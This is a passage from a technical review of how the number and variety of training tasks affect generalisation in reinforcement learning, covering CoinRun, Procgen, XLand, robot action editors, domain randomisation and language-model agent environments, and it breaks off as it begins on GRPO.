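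The result fits the bandit experiments of Mikulik and colleagues, who drew a new task for every round. With an unlimited supply of tasks, the strategy that is best for the training distribution is also best for new tasks from it.

Later studies separate the number of tasks from the range they cover. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the switch from memorising to generalising also occurs when some kinds of task are more common than others. The point at which it occurs does not depend on the test tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varies the range by drawing training tasks only from directions within a certain angle of a central one. Once that angle reached about 120°, the network could also solve tasks pointing the opposite way, which were absent from its training data. This threshold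 was about the same regardless of the number of dimensions.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise proves that diverse tasks can lead to success in regions where the training distribution has no tasks. These results are compatible with the limits of the generalisation bound because they rely on extra structure, namely that in a linear problem the method that works in one direction works in every other.

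These networks learned from known answers and did not have to explore, so the thresholds are not estimates for reinforcement learning. The closest test in reinforcement learning is *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026). It uses a grid world called Banyan, where an agent moves and combines objects to make a goal object. The rules for combining objects stay the same, but the floor plan, the objects required and the structure of the recipe can each vary separately. The agent trained on one set of tasks, then continued training on a new set.

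More variety in floor plans, objects or recipe structure brought the agent's initial success on the new set closer to the level it had reached on the old one. Only variety in recipe structure also made the agent better at the old set after it had trained on the new one. Seth and colleagues explain that an agent can follow the same order of steps with a new floor plan or new objects, but needs a new order for a new recipe structure.

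Seth and colleagues then trained the agent on ten sets of tasks, one after another. With moderate variety, its success rate at the end of each set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With the greatest variety, it rose only from 79% on the third to 81% on the tenth. Success on the first set still climbed from 77% to 93% with no further practice on it, so the agent was improving at what all the sets had in common but learning little specific to the current one. Larger networks, a transformer memory and three methods designed for continual learning did not remove the plateau, and the same pattern appeared in a separate physics game. They suspect that the features an agent learns early on bias everything it learns afterwards, but they have not tested this.

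## How many training tasks does it take to generalise to new ones?

The most direct way to measure the effect of breadth is to fix the total amount of training and vary only the number of levels it covers. If the score on new levels then rises, extra practice can't be the reason. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues ran this experiment in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using CoinRun, a platform game they had built for the purpose.

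### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and only the coin gives a reward. A program builds each level from a random seed, which determines the level's length, the heights of its sections and how often obstacles appear.

Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on a new level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The researchers tested two networks, a small one from early work on Atari and a deeper one, and ran the experiment five times for each, with new sets of levels each time. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

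| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

An agent trained on 100 levels spent about 2.5 million steps on each, enough for thousands of attempts. It solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new levels. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels saw about two million, most of them only once, and did at least as well on new levels as any other agent.

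The number of levels needed depends on the learner as well as the game. The deeper network's generalisation gap fell below two points at 4,000 levels, while the small network needed 16,000. With only 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues also improved the score on new levels by penalising large weights, by covering parts of the screen with coloured rectangles and, most of all, by making the agent act more randomly.

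Training scores followed a less expected pattern in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of the game with several coins scattered across a larger level. The agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. After two billion steps, the average score on the training levels was 14.0 with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with unlimited levels. The score on new levels rose as the number of training levels increased, from 2.2 with 100 to 15.9 with unlimited levels.

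The training score rises again as more levels are added, even though a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an *implicit curriculum*. A large set contains levels of many difficulties, and skills learned on the easy ones help with the hard ones. An agent that memorises each level separately gets no such help. Part of the rise probably reflects faster learning, because two billion steps were too few to finish learning this game. With unlimited levels, the score settled at about 20 after some six billion steps.

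### From 1,000 levels to 100,000

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment on the 16 games of Procgen, which include CoinRun. Agents trained for 200 million steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, they overfitted badly to small sets of levels, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, the training score again rose once the set was large enough.

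A single training run took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so it was impractical to draw the full curve for every new algorithm. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, or 200 in the easier version of the games. They chose 500 because agents begin to generalise at around that number. It is not enough for full generalisation, which leaves room for better algorithms to improve.

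They also tested a setup closer to the old Atari benchmark, in which an agent plays the same levels in the same order and restarts from the first whenever it fails. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but testing them on the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

In a later competition, even well-tuned agents did worse when they trained on a small set of levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of ten finalist teams on 20 games, with eight million training steps per game. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible score, the winning team averaged 0.61 with 200 training levels and 0.77 with unlimited levels. Every other finalist also did better with unlimited levels, though teams could enter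 different code for the two conditions. The team that came second with 200 levels was seventh with unlimited levels.

In MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, 1,000 training levels were enough to bring the score on new levels close to the training score. Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, contrast this with two Procgen games that needed more than 10,000 levels, and attribute the difference to the greater variety of Procgen levels.

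That comparison has two weaknesses. The MiniGrid agents trained for only 10 to 20 million steps, against 200 million in Procgen, and they used a different method, which combined imitation with a bonus for exploring. Visual variety also can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier CoinRun study included a maze game with only walls, empty squares and a goal, and it needed more levels than CoinRun. With 16,000 training mazes, agents solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 100,000 training mazes. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that generalising was harder because the agent could see only a small patch of the maze and had to remember the rest.

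### Generating new goals as well as new levels

Every level of CoinRun has the same goal, whereas DeepMind's XLand generates goals as well as levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that lays out a 3D landscape, places cubes, spheres and other objects in it, and gives each of up to three players a goal. It builds goals from simple relations such as "near", "on", "holding" and "seeing", joined by "and", "or" and "not". Hide and seek needs only "seeing". The seeker earns reward while it sees the hider, and the hider earns reward while the seeker doesn't see it. The agent receives its goal as an input, along with a first-person view of the scene.

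After training on about 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward on every held-out level that a person could solve, with no further training. It also played versions of hide and seek and Capture the Flag reasonably well, though it had trained on neither.

Earning some reward is a low standard, because a level lasts 900 steps and gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the goal is met. An agent that meets the goal by chance for a single step passes. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful rather than optimal for any one task. For example, it would move objects around until it recognised that it had met its goal. Training it for a further 100 million steps on a new task often improved its score drastically. Training from scratch for the same number of steps often failed completely, which is good evidence that the agent had learned something reusable from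 the earlier games.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of XLand tasks did not produce a capable agent, even though the distribution included many games. The researchers had to keep changing the mix of tasks as the agent improved.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) by giving each task its own *production rules* for how the world works. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some or all of the rules can be hidden, so an agent that needs the purple cube may have to experiment to find out how to make one.

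The team trained its agent, AdA, by memory-based meta-learning, giving it up to six consecutive attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. On new tasks, AdA explored in its first attempts, then refined what had worked. On held-out tasks designed by hand, it improved about as fast as trained human players.

XLand's rules and goals allow more than $10^{40}$ different tasks, so an agent can train on only a tiny fraction of them. AdA trained on a large pool sampled in advance, with a filter that skipped tasks too easy or too hard for the agent at the time. A richer training distribution improved its ability to adapt, as did a larger network and a longer memory. A standard recurrent network, an older design with a more limited memory, failed to adapt in this environment.

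Kinetix, which Michael Matthews, Michael Beukman and colleagues released in 2024, applies a similar approach to two-dimensional physics. Its generator assembles tens of millions of tasks from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. In every task, the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones. An agent trained on these tasks could solve some human-designed tasks it had not seen. Training it further on a chosen task also worked much better than training from scratch, and solved some tasks that training from scratch could not. However, more variety does not always improve results, as the plateau in Banyan showed.

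### More tasks or more data?

Some agents learn *offline*, from recordings of earlier play, without acting in the environment during training. Each task added to their training normally brings its own recordings, so the variety and amount of data grow together. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two in games where several agents must cooperate.

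The researchers used four games. In one, warehouse robots fetch shelves without colliding. In another, agents gather food that may be too heavy for one to lift alone. The other two are a simplified version of StarCraft combat and a puzzle about connecting pairs of points without blocking a teammate. A task is one configuration of a game, such as a warehouse of a certain size with four robots. For each game, the researchers trained models on different numbers of tasks, from one up to a maximum of five to ten depending on the game, then tested them on four to twelve others.

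Averaged over three learning algorithms, training on several tasks multiplied the score on held-out tasks as follows.

| Game | Training tasks available | Largest gain over one training task |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 8 | 5.4 times |
| Combat | 5 | 3.2 times |
| Connecting points | 10 | 2.9 times |
| Gathering food | 5 | 1.3 times |

The mean gain is 3.2 times. These ratios depend heavily on the starting point, and the game with the largest gain did not have the best final result. In the warehouse, the best algorithm ended at 0.62 of the score reached by the agents that had produced the recordings. In the food game, where the gain was only 1.3 times, the best algorithm reached 0.80. One algorithm got worse at the food game as tasks were added, possibly because most of the recordings showed expert play and that algorithm learns better from a mixture of good and bad play.

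To test the effect of data alone, Hidaoui and colleagues kept the set of warehouse tasks fixed and increased the recordings about fivefold. Scores rose on the training tasks but levelled off on held-out tasks. When they added warehouse tasks instead, scores fell on the training tasks but kept rising on new ones. This supports the claim that the variety of tasks matters more than the quantity of data. It also fits a bound they derive, in which the possible error grows with a new task's distance from the nearest training task. They ran the data experiment only in the warehouse, so in the other three games some of the gain from adding tasks could still come from having more recordings.

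In the warehouse, scores on both training and held-out tasks also rose as the network grew from 116,000 weights to about 6 million. Earlier work with the same type of model on single tasks had found that the smallest of these sizes worked best, so larger networks may be more useful when training covers many tasks.

### Correcting a robot's actions

The clearest recent evidence that a narrow source can do harm comes from *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, a study of simulated robot arms by Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026). They started with a policy trained on demonstrations of 130 household tasks, such as putting a mug on a plate or turning off a stove. They froze this base policy and used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the editor, which adjusts each action before the robot carries it out. They trained the editor on 2, 16 or 112 of the tasks and tested it on 18 others,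 where the base policy alone succeeded about 23% of the time.

They compared three methods. The first lets the editor replace the action entirely but penalises differences from the base policy's proposal. The second applies the same penalty to a correction that the editor adds to the proposal. The third gives the correction a fixed maximum size and no penalty.

| Method | 2 source tasks | 16 source tasks | 112 source tasks |
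|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with penalty | 5.4% | 40.3% | 57.6% |
| Correction with penalty | 19.7% | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| Correction with maximum size | 1.0% | 23.1% | 50.0% |

All three editors trained on two tasks made the robot worse at the held-out tasks, which is negative transfer, even though they succeeded 87% to 94% of the time on their own training tasks. The worst editor failed almost every held-out attempt that the base policy would have completed, and it turned a failure into a success in only 0.5% of all attempts. With 112 source tasks, the same method turned failure into success in 37% of attempts and success into failure in 10%.

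Sixteen tasks were enough for two of the methods to improve on the base policy by a wide margin, but the third stayed near the base level in each of three training runs. As with the two networks in CoinRun, the number of tasks required depended on how the agent learned. The full-length 112-task results come from one run per method, but in three shorter runs of each method, success ranged from 35% to 61%, always above the base policy's rate.

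To check whether extra practice could explain the benefit of more source tasks, Huang and colleagues tested the third method's 112-task editor early in training. After 1.63 million actions, close to the two-task editor's 1.53 million, it already succeeded on 44% of held-out attempts. It had practised each source task for about 15,000 actions on average, compared with 765,000 for the two-task editor. Another seven-fold increase in practice added only six percentage points.

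By then, the two-task editor's policy had been updated almost five times as often as the 112-task editor's, which might have made it fit its tasks too closely. But the 112-task editor scored 51% after nearly as many updates, so the number of updates doesn't explain the difference either. However, the 112-task editor started with 5,600 demonstrations instead of 100, and no comparison removed that advantage.

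The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The base policy had to replan after every five actions to work with the editor, but it normally carries out eight actions at a time and succeeds on 41% of held-out attempts. The 112-task editors improved on that figure by 7 to 17 points, which is useful but much less than their gain over the 23% baseline. The harm from narrow training also looks correspondingly worse when measured against 41%.

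The editors sometimes learned very simple corrections. The researchers averaged the third method's corrections over its source tasks and applied the average to every held-out task. The robot succeeded 45% of the time, against 48% with the full editor, a difference small enough to be chance. For this method, breadth may have helped mainly by averaging out adjustments that suited only one task. The same substitution lowered the other two methods' success rates by 12 and 18 percentage points, so their editors must have been responding to the robot's situation.

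A smaller experiment with a two-armed robot in a different simulator also showed the risk of narrow training. An editor trained on four tasks raised success on those tasks from 75% to 84% but cut success on 12 others from 71% to 25%.

### How different were the new tasks?

None of these experiments measured how success on a distant task changes with the number of training tasks. In CoinRun, Procgen and MiniGrid, the same generator made the training and test levels, so the curves show near transfer. The Procgen competition included four games that the teams had never seen, but each entry trained a new agent on each of them. This tested whether a learning method worked on a new game, but not whether skill at one game helped with another.

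The cooperative games used larger problems in testing than in training. The warehouse models trained with at most eight robots and were tested with 16 or 32, sometimes in much larger buildings. In the puzzle about connecting points, the training grids were up to 39 squares across and the test grids up to 72. This is a demanding form of extrapolation, but the researchers trained a separate model for each game and never tested a model on a different game.

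In the robot study, the held-out tasks were new only to the editor, because the base policy had already learned from demonstrations of all 130 tasks. Ten of the 18 held-out tasks also took place in scenes from the source tasks. On the eight tasks set in new scenes, the second method's editor, trained on 112 tasks, rescued 27% of attempts, compared with 42% on the ten in familiar scenes.

XLand came closest to testing a different task, because Capture the Flag has rules the agent had not seen in training. But the controls and physics were the same as in training, and the goal combined familiar relations. The agent had to get its own cube and its opponent's cube onto the same patch of floor.

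## Which features of the training tasks need to vary?

Suppose a robot learns to lift boxes with a two-finger gripper. The boxes come in a thousand colours, but every one weighs 200 grams. If each finger presses with force $F$, friction can hold a box of mass $m$ only if

$$2\mu F \geq mg$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². With $\mu = 0.5$, a 200-gram box needs about 2 newtons. A policy that always presses with 3 newtons lifts every training box. So does a policy that starts at 3 newtons and presses harder when it feels the box slip. Both earn the full return, and a million more colours would not separate them. But an 800-gram box needs nearly 8 newtons, and the first policy drops it.

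The generalisation gap does not reveal this, because new boxes from the same generator also weigh 200 grams. Varying the colours only stops the agent's grip from depending on a particular colour.

### Covering the combinations

Suppose the designer varies both colour and weight, using ten colours and ten weights from 200 grams to 2 kilograms, which makes 100 combinations. To save effort, the designer might train on all ten colours at 200 grams and all ten weights in red. These 19 boxes include every colour and every weight, but a policy that presses harder only when a *red* box slips can lift all 19 and will drop the other 81.

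Pairing each colour with a single weight requires only ten boxes, but the agent can then set its grip by colour and never learn to respond to slipping. Testing it on a few heavy boxes in other colours would show which of these two policies it had learned.

Covering each feature separately becomes more tempting as the number of features grows. Five features with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, but 50 changes are enough to show every value once. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how much performance a robot loses when its training data covers the features separately. Their robots learned by imitating demonstrations, so the results may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

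In simulation, when only two features varied, demonstrations collected with about 20 changes gave nearly the same success as demonstrations of all 100 combinations. With five features, success was lower, and only one strategy for limiting changes clearly beat choosing combinations at random. It changed one feature at a time and kept the earlier changes, so it produced more varied combinations than returning to the same starting point each time.

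A real robot had to put a fork in a container. The researchers collected 160 demonstrations that varied the fork, its position, the container, the table's height and its surface, one feature at a time. They then tested the robot in 90 settings that combined two changes that had appeared only separately in the demonstrations.

| Training data | Successes out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Varied demonstrations plus a large earlier robot data set | 59 |
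| Varied demonstrations alone | 28 |
| Unvaried demonstrations plus the earlier data set | 22 |

Features that affect only appearance combined well with others. With a new fork on a new table surface, the robot succeeded in eight of nine settings. With a new fork position and a new table height, it succeeded in two of nine, probably because both features change the movement needed to grasp the fork. Training needs to cover more combinations of physical features that interact in this way.

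### Domain randomisation

A simulator makes it cheap to vary many features together. Domain randomisation uses this to prepare a policy for a real robot whose exact properties the designer doesn't know. The procedure has five steps:

1. The designer chooses which parameters to vary, such as friction, mass, motor strength, sensor noise or lighting.
2. Each parameter gets a range. For a four-legged robot with an arm, *ODYSSEY* (2025) uses friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0 and motor gains (how strongly the motors respond to commands) from 80% to 120% of normal. It also varies the mass at the end of the arm, because the robot will carry different loads.
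3. The simulator samples values from these ranges. Some stay fixed for a whole episode or longer, while others change as the robot moves. The sprinting humanoid in *Push the Limit* (2026), for instance, gets a random shove every 5 to 10 seconds.
4. The agent trains across the sampled simulations.
5. The designer runs the policy on the real robot, which is in effect one more context.

If the real robot fails, the designer usually adjusts the ranges and trains again. After several rounds, the test is no longer purely zero-shot, because the real robot's failures have shaped the training distribution.

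Very wide ranges can produce an overcautious compromise, and very narrow ones can also hurt performance. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. Three sets are too few to locate the best range.

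### OpenAI's robot hand

In the best-known attempt to set the ranges automatically, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). They trained its policy entirely in simulation, using a method they called automatic domain randomisation. Ordinary software worked out the sequence of turns, and the policy only had to carry them out.

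Training starts with a single simulated environment, calibrated to the real hand. From time to time, the algorithm picks one parameter, sets it to the upper or lower end of its current range, and samples the others as usual. It records how well the policy does and, once it has enough results for that end of the range, averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, the algorithm moves that end outwards by a fixed step, so the policy meets harder conditions only once it does well on easier ones. If the average is below a low threshold, the algorithm moves that end inwards.

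To measure the breadth of the distribution, the researchers averaged the logarithm of the range widths over all $d$ parameters:

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

where $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the two ends of range $i$. An increase of 0.7 means that the ranges are about twice as wide on average.

They first tested the method on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. Each trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The simulated trials used the manually set ranges, and each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

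| Training ranges | Breadth $H$ | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, 14 days | −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, after 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, after 4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, after 14 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest and largest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first and fourth policies had the same training time and settings and did about equally well in simulation. On the real hand, the one with the wider ranges had five times as many successes.

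This comparison is somewhat unfair to setting ranges by hand, because the team had tuned the hand-set ranges for an earlier version of the equipment. A policy averaged 18.8 successes on that version, but only 4.0 after the hardware and simulator changed. So part of the automatic method's advantage was that nobody had to retune it. The longest run also used much more computing power, which accounts for some of its lead.

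On the Rubik's cube, a policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 successful moves, and one trained for about as long with automatically set ranges averaged 3.8. A policy trained for months, on the equivalent of thousands of years of simulated experience, averaged 26.8 when sensors in the cube reported the angles of its faces. In two of ten trials, it completed a sequence as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube. When cameras supplied the angles instead, the average fell to 12.8 and no trial completed the full sequence.

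The policy used its memory to adapt. In simulation, its first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Wiping its memory partway through a trial slowed it down again. After the policy had handled the cube for a few seconds, the researchers could also predict the cube's size from the policy's memory with over 80% accuracy, but their predictions of its mass were close to chance. The policy seems to have tracked the features that most affected its movements.

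The vision system, a separate network that located the cube, only needed to ignore the variation. When it was trained without randomised images, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4° in simulation and 129° on real images, about as bad as a random guess. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

Automatic widening doesn't determine which features need to vary. The designer still chooses the parameters, and the algorithm widens each range according to what the policy can handle, whether or not the real robot will need it. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², although gravity on the real hand was always 9.8 m/s². Such variation may still help by approximating the effects of forces that the simulator models incorrectly, but the algorithm doesn't check whether it does.

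### How robot learning chooses variation now

According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, designers still set most randomisation ranges by trial and error. But they now try to measure more first, fitting the simulator to the real robot where possible and randomising only what remains uncertain. An early reason for doing so came in 2018, when a four-legged robot trained with randomised physics walked outside the simulator only after researchers had also improved their model of its motors.

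*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same advice and warns that sampling each simulator parameter independently can produce robots that could not exist. A policy trained on them may learn to ignore relationships that hold in reality, so the ranges should respect the dependencies between parameters. This problem is the reverse of the one with the red boxes, where the training data contained a dependency that the test did not.

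*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a system that randomises far fewer parameters than a comparable earlier one, but over wider ranges, because this made tuning easier. Randomising the motor gains, as *ODYSSEY* does, brought no clear benefit on the real bicycle. Policies trained with and without randomisation scored about the same in simulation, so only real trials could show which variation mattered.

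Gradual widening is also used in simpler forms. In *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), randomisation begins once the agent's success rate is high enough, and the ranges then grow on a schedule towards limits the designer has set. Starting with large variation made training unstable. He and Xu also describe DrEureka, a 2024 system in which a language model proposes the ranges. Its configurations matched human-designed ones, but they consider it an open question whether such a method suits safety-critical choices.

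He and Xu conclude that variation relevant to the target matters more than the amount of data. In one study they cite, success in new places rose with the number of different environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Another found that broad, unstructured variety worked well for changes in appearance, but matched demonstrations of the same scene from both robots worked better for a change of robot body. He and Xu add that their conclusion would be in doubt if irrelevant variety consistently beat targeted coverage in a controlled experiment.

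### Trajectories, tasks and environments

For software agents, the features that change are often rules, such as which commands a program accepts. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that developers use the phrase "environment scaling" for three different things. They define an environment as a set of executable rules,

$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, \mathcal{O}, \Omega, \mathcal{Y})$$

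which lists the possible states, the available actions, the way actions change the state, the possible observations, the way states produce observations, and the feedback signals. A task adds a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a test of success. A trajectory is the record of one attempt.

*Trajectory scaling* adds more or better attempts at largely the same tasks. For an agent that shops online, this could mean another thousand attempts at the same purchases. *Task scaling* adds new goals under the same rules, such as other products and budgets. *Environment scaling* adds environments with meaningfully different rules. One shop might accept different search commands, another might empty the basket after ten minutes, and a third might report a failed payment only at the end.

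Many projects produce all three, so Zhang and colleagues classify each project by its main product and then check whether the rules changed. A generator that builds many websites only to support particular tasks counts as task scaling. To count as environment scaling, it must produce a reusable environment with new rules. Zhang and colleagues include feedback signals in the environment, but *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes the reward in the task. A comparison between studies should therefore state which components changed.

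They argue for environment scaling by comparing what each kind of training optimises. Let $V(\mathcal{E})$ be an agent's average return on the tasks in environment $\mathcal{E}$ after a fixed number of adaptation steps. Adding tasks within one environment $\mathcal{E}_0$ raises $V(\mathcal{E}_0)$. An agent that will face changed rules needs a high average over many environments, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E} \sim p(\mathcal{E})}[V(\mathcal{E})]$, and only environment scaling trains for that directly. It also makes the agent practise working out new rules, because a fixed strategy keeps failing.

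This shows that the two objectives differ, but progress on one may still bring progress on the other. For example, an agent that learns to check the result of each action while shopping for many products might do the same in a shop with new rules. Zhang and colleagues measure the mismatch as the average absolute difference between $V(\mathcal{E})$ and $V(\mathcal{E}_0)$. But even an ideal agent would show a mismatch if some environments were harder than others.

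Their test of whether two environments differ has a related weakness. Two environments count as different if any agent in a chosen set could produce different observations, actions or feedback in them. Two shops with different background colours would therefore count as different, although the right actions are the same in both. A thousand environments can pass this test while varying only in ways that don't affect the right actions. Zhang and colleagues partly allow for this by asking developers to report which components vary between environments, as well as the number of environments.

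Zhang and colleagues also discuss several objections. One is that a few carefully built environments with reliable scoring are more useful than thousands of generated ones. They agree that expert design is often the fastest way to a good test, but think generators are needed to make controlled changes of rules easy. A second objection is that many agents will only work under one stable set of rules, where new tasks within those rules bring most of the benefit. They largely accept this and limit their claim to agents that must adapt to new rules. Some critics would rather collect experience from real platforms, since agents may learn the quirks of synthetic ones. Others would first improve how the agent learns. Zhang and colleagues reply that both efforts still benefit from environments in which researchers can change one rule at a time.

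The position paper leaves its central claim untested. A direct test would train three copies of one model with the same number of interactions and the same amount of compute. The first copy would repeat a fixed set of tasks, the second would get new tasks under the same rules, and the third would get both new tasks and new rules. All three would then be tested in environments with unfamiliar rules, both zero-shot and after some practice. If the second copy did as well as the third, the claim would be wrong. Testing each kind of rule separately would also show whether practice with changed commands helps when the delay in feedback changes instead.

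### Richer observations and longer plans

Environments are expensive to build, so a developer may have to train on only one or two. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a single environment a better source. They trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on one of four text environments at a time and tested it on the others. In WebShop, the agent buys products that match a request. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target on a small grid. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, and in SciWorld, it runs experiments in a simulated laboratory.

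The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so two starting models were prepared. The first was trained briefly with reinforcement learning on WebShop. The second then learned from recorded play in SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. Each experiment ran for 150 training steps and was repeated three times.

The table shows the results for the second starting model. The last column gives the average change in success rate across the three environments not used in training.

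| Trained on | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Gain on its own tasks (points) | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 20.2 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 28.7 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 60.6 | 6.7 |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell below the starting model's, so the sources differ only in how much they harmed performance elsewhere. Training on SciWorld or Sokoban did the least harm. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the richness of those environments' observations, which they measured by length, and to the complexity of the planning required, which they measured by the number of steps per attempt, counting a failure as 50. WebShop has long observations but needs little planning, and ALFWorld has short observations.

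The realism of the training task was a poor predictor of transfer. ALFWorld's chores resemble SciWorld's experiments far more than Sokoban's grid puzzles do, yet the model trained on Sokoban succeeded in 13% of SciWorld tasks, compared with 10% for the model trained on ALFWorld.

The size of the gain on the training task can't fully explain why training on ALFWorld did the most harm. To test whether the harm came from how much training changed the model, Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the gain there reached 68 points. The average loss elsewhere rose to 4.7 points, still less than the 6.7 points for ALFWorld.

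Four environments are still a very small sample. Their ranking by observation length has a correlation of only 0.4 with their ranking by harm avoided, and their ranking by steps has a correlation of 0.6. Even a perfect match would occur by chance once in 24 times, and Liu and colleagues picked the two features after seeing the results. SciWorld also had an advantage, because most of the recorded play used to prepare the second model came from it.

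They obtained stronger evidence by changing one feature. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to the observations without changing the goals, actions or rewards. They added descriptions of dusty mugs and rusty spoons to ALFWorld, advertisements and unsuitable products to WebShop, and objects in squares the player couldn't reach to Sokoban. They increased the amount of text until it began to interfere with learning.

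| Starting model | Trained on | Reported change in success elsewhere | Change recalculated from the success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ALFWorld | +32.6% | +20% |
| First | WebShop | +35.5% | +22% |
| First | Sokoban | +42.5% | +30% |
| Second | ALFWorld | +7.0% | +7% |
| Second | WebShop | +33.4% | +33% |
| Second | Sokoban | +5.7% | +6% |

These are relative changes compared with training on the original observations. The reported figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives 7.0% for the first row, apparently a mix-up with the fourth. For the first starting model, the reported changes are also larger than those calculated from the table's success rates. With either set of figures, average success outside the training task rose in all six cases. However, 14 of the 15 individual scores remained below the starting model's, so the added text mostly reduced the damage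 from narrow training.

The amount of clutter in an observation differs between environments, so this result may not conflict with He and Xu, even though irrelevant variation helped. An agent that has learned to pick out the useful sentences in ALFWorld should cope better with a page of shopping results, and its success in WebShop did rise from 15% to 24% with the first starting model. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since its success in Sokoban, which has the longest observations, fell from 14% to 11%. Adding the same sentences to every observation would help show whether length or variety was responsible.

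Two other choices also affected performance outside the training environment. Letting the model reason in writing before each action usually helped. Without it, the second starting model trained on ALFWorld succeeded in 1% of WebShop tasks instead of 30.5%. The recorded play used to prepare that model limited losses only in the environments it covered. After training on Sokoban, success in WebShop, which the recordings covered, fell by 11% in relative terms for the second model and by 56% for the first. After training on WebShop, success in Sokoban, which the recordings did not cover, fell by 36% for the second model and rose by 2% for the first.

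## Does reinforcement learning on mathematics or code improve a language model elsewhere?

Most published work on reinforcement learning for language models uses mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers. This training usually raises scores on new problems of the same kind, but its effect on other tasks is much less predictable. Training on mathematics often improves performance on code, for example, but training on the same set of mathematics problems made one model better at planning and another worse.

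### How verifiable rewards change a model

In the most common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each answer earns a reward of 1 if its result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage depends on how it compares with the whole group of answers the model wrote to the same problem. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, give the formula for the advantage of answer $i$:

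$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes every word of an answer more probable if the answer's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too fast.

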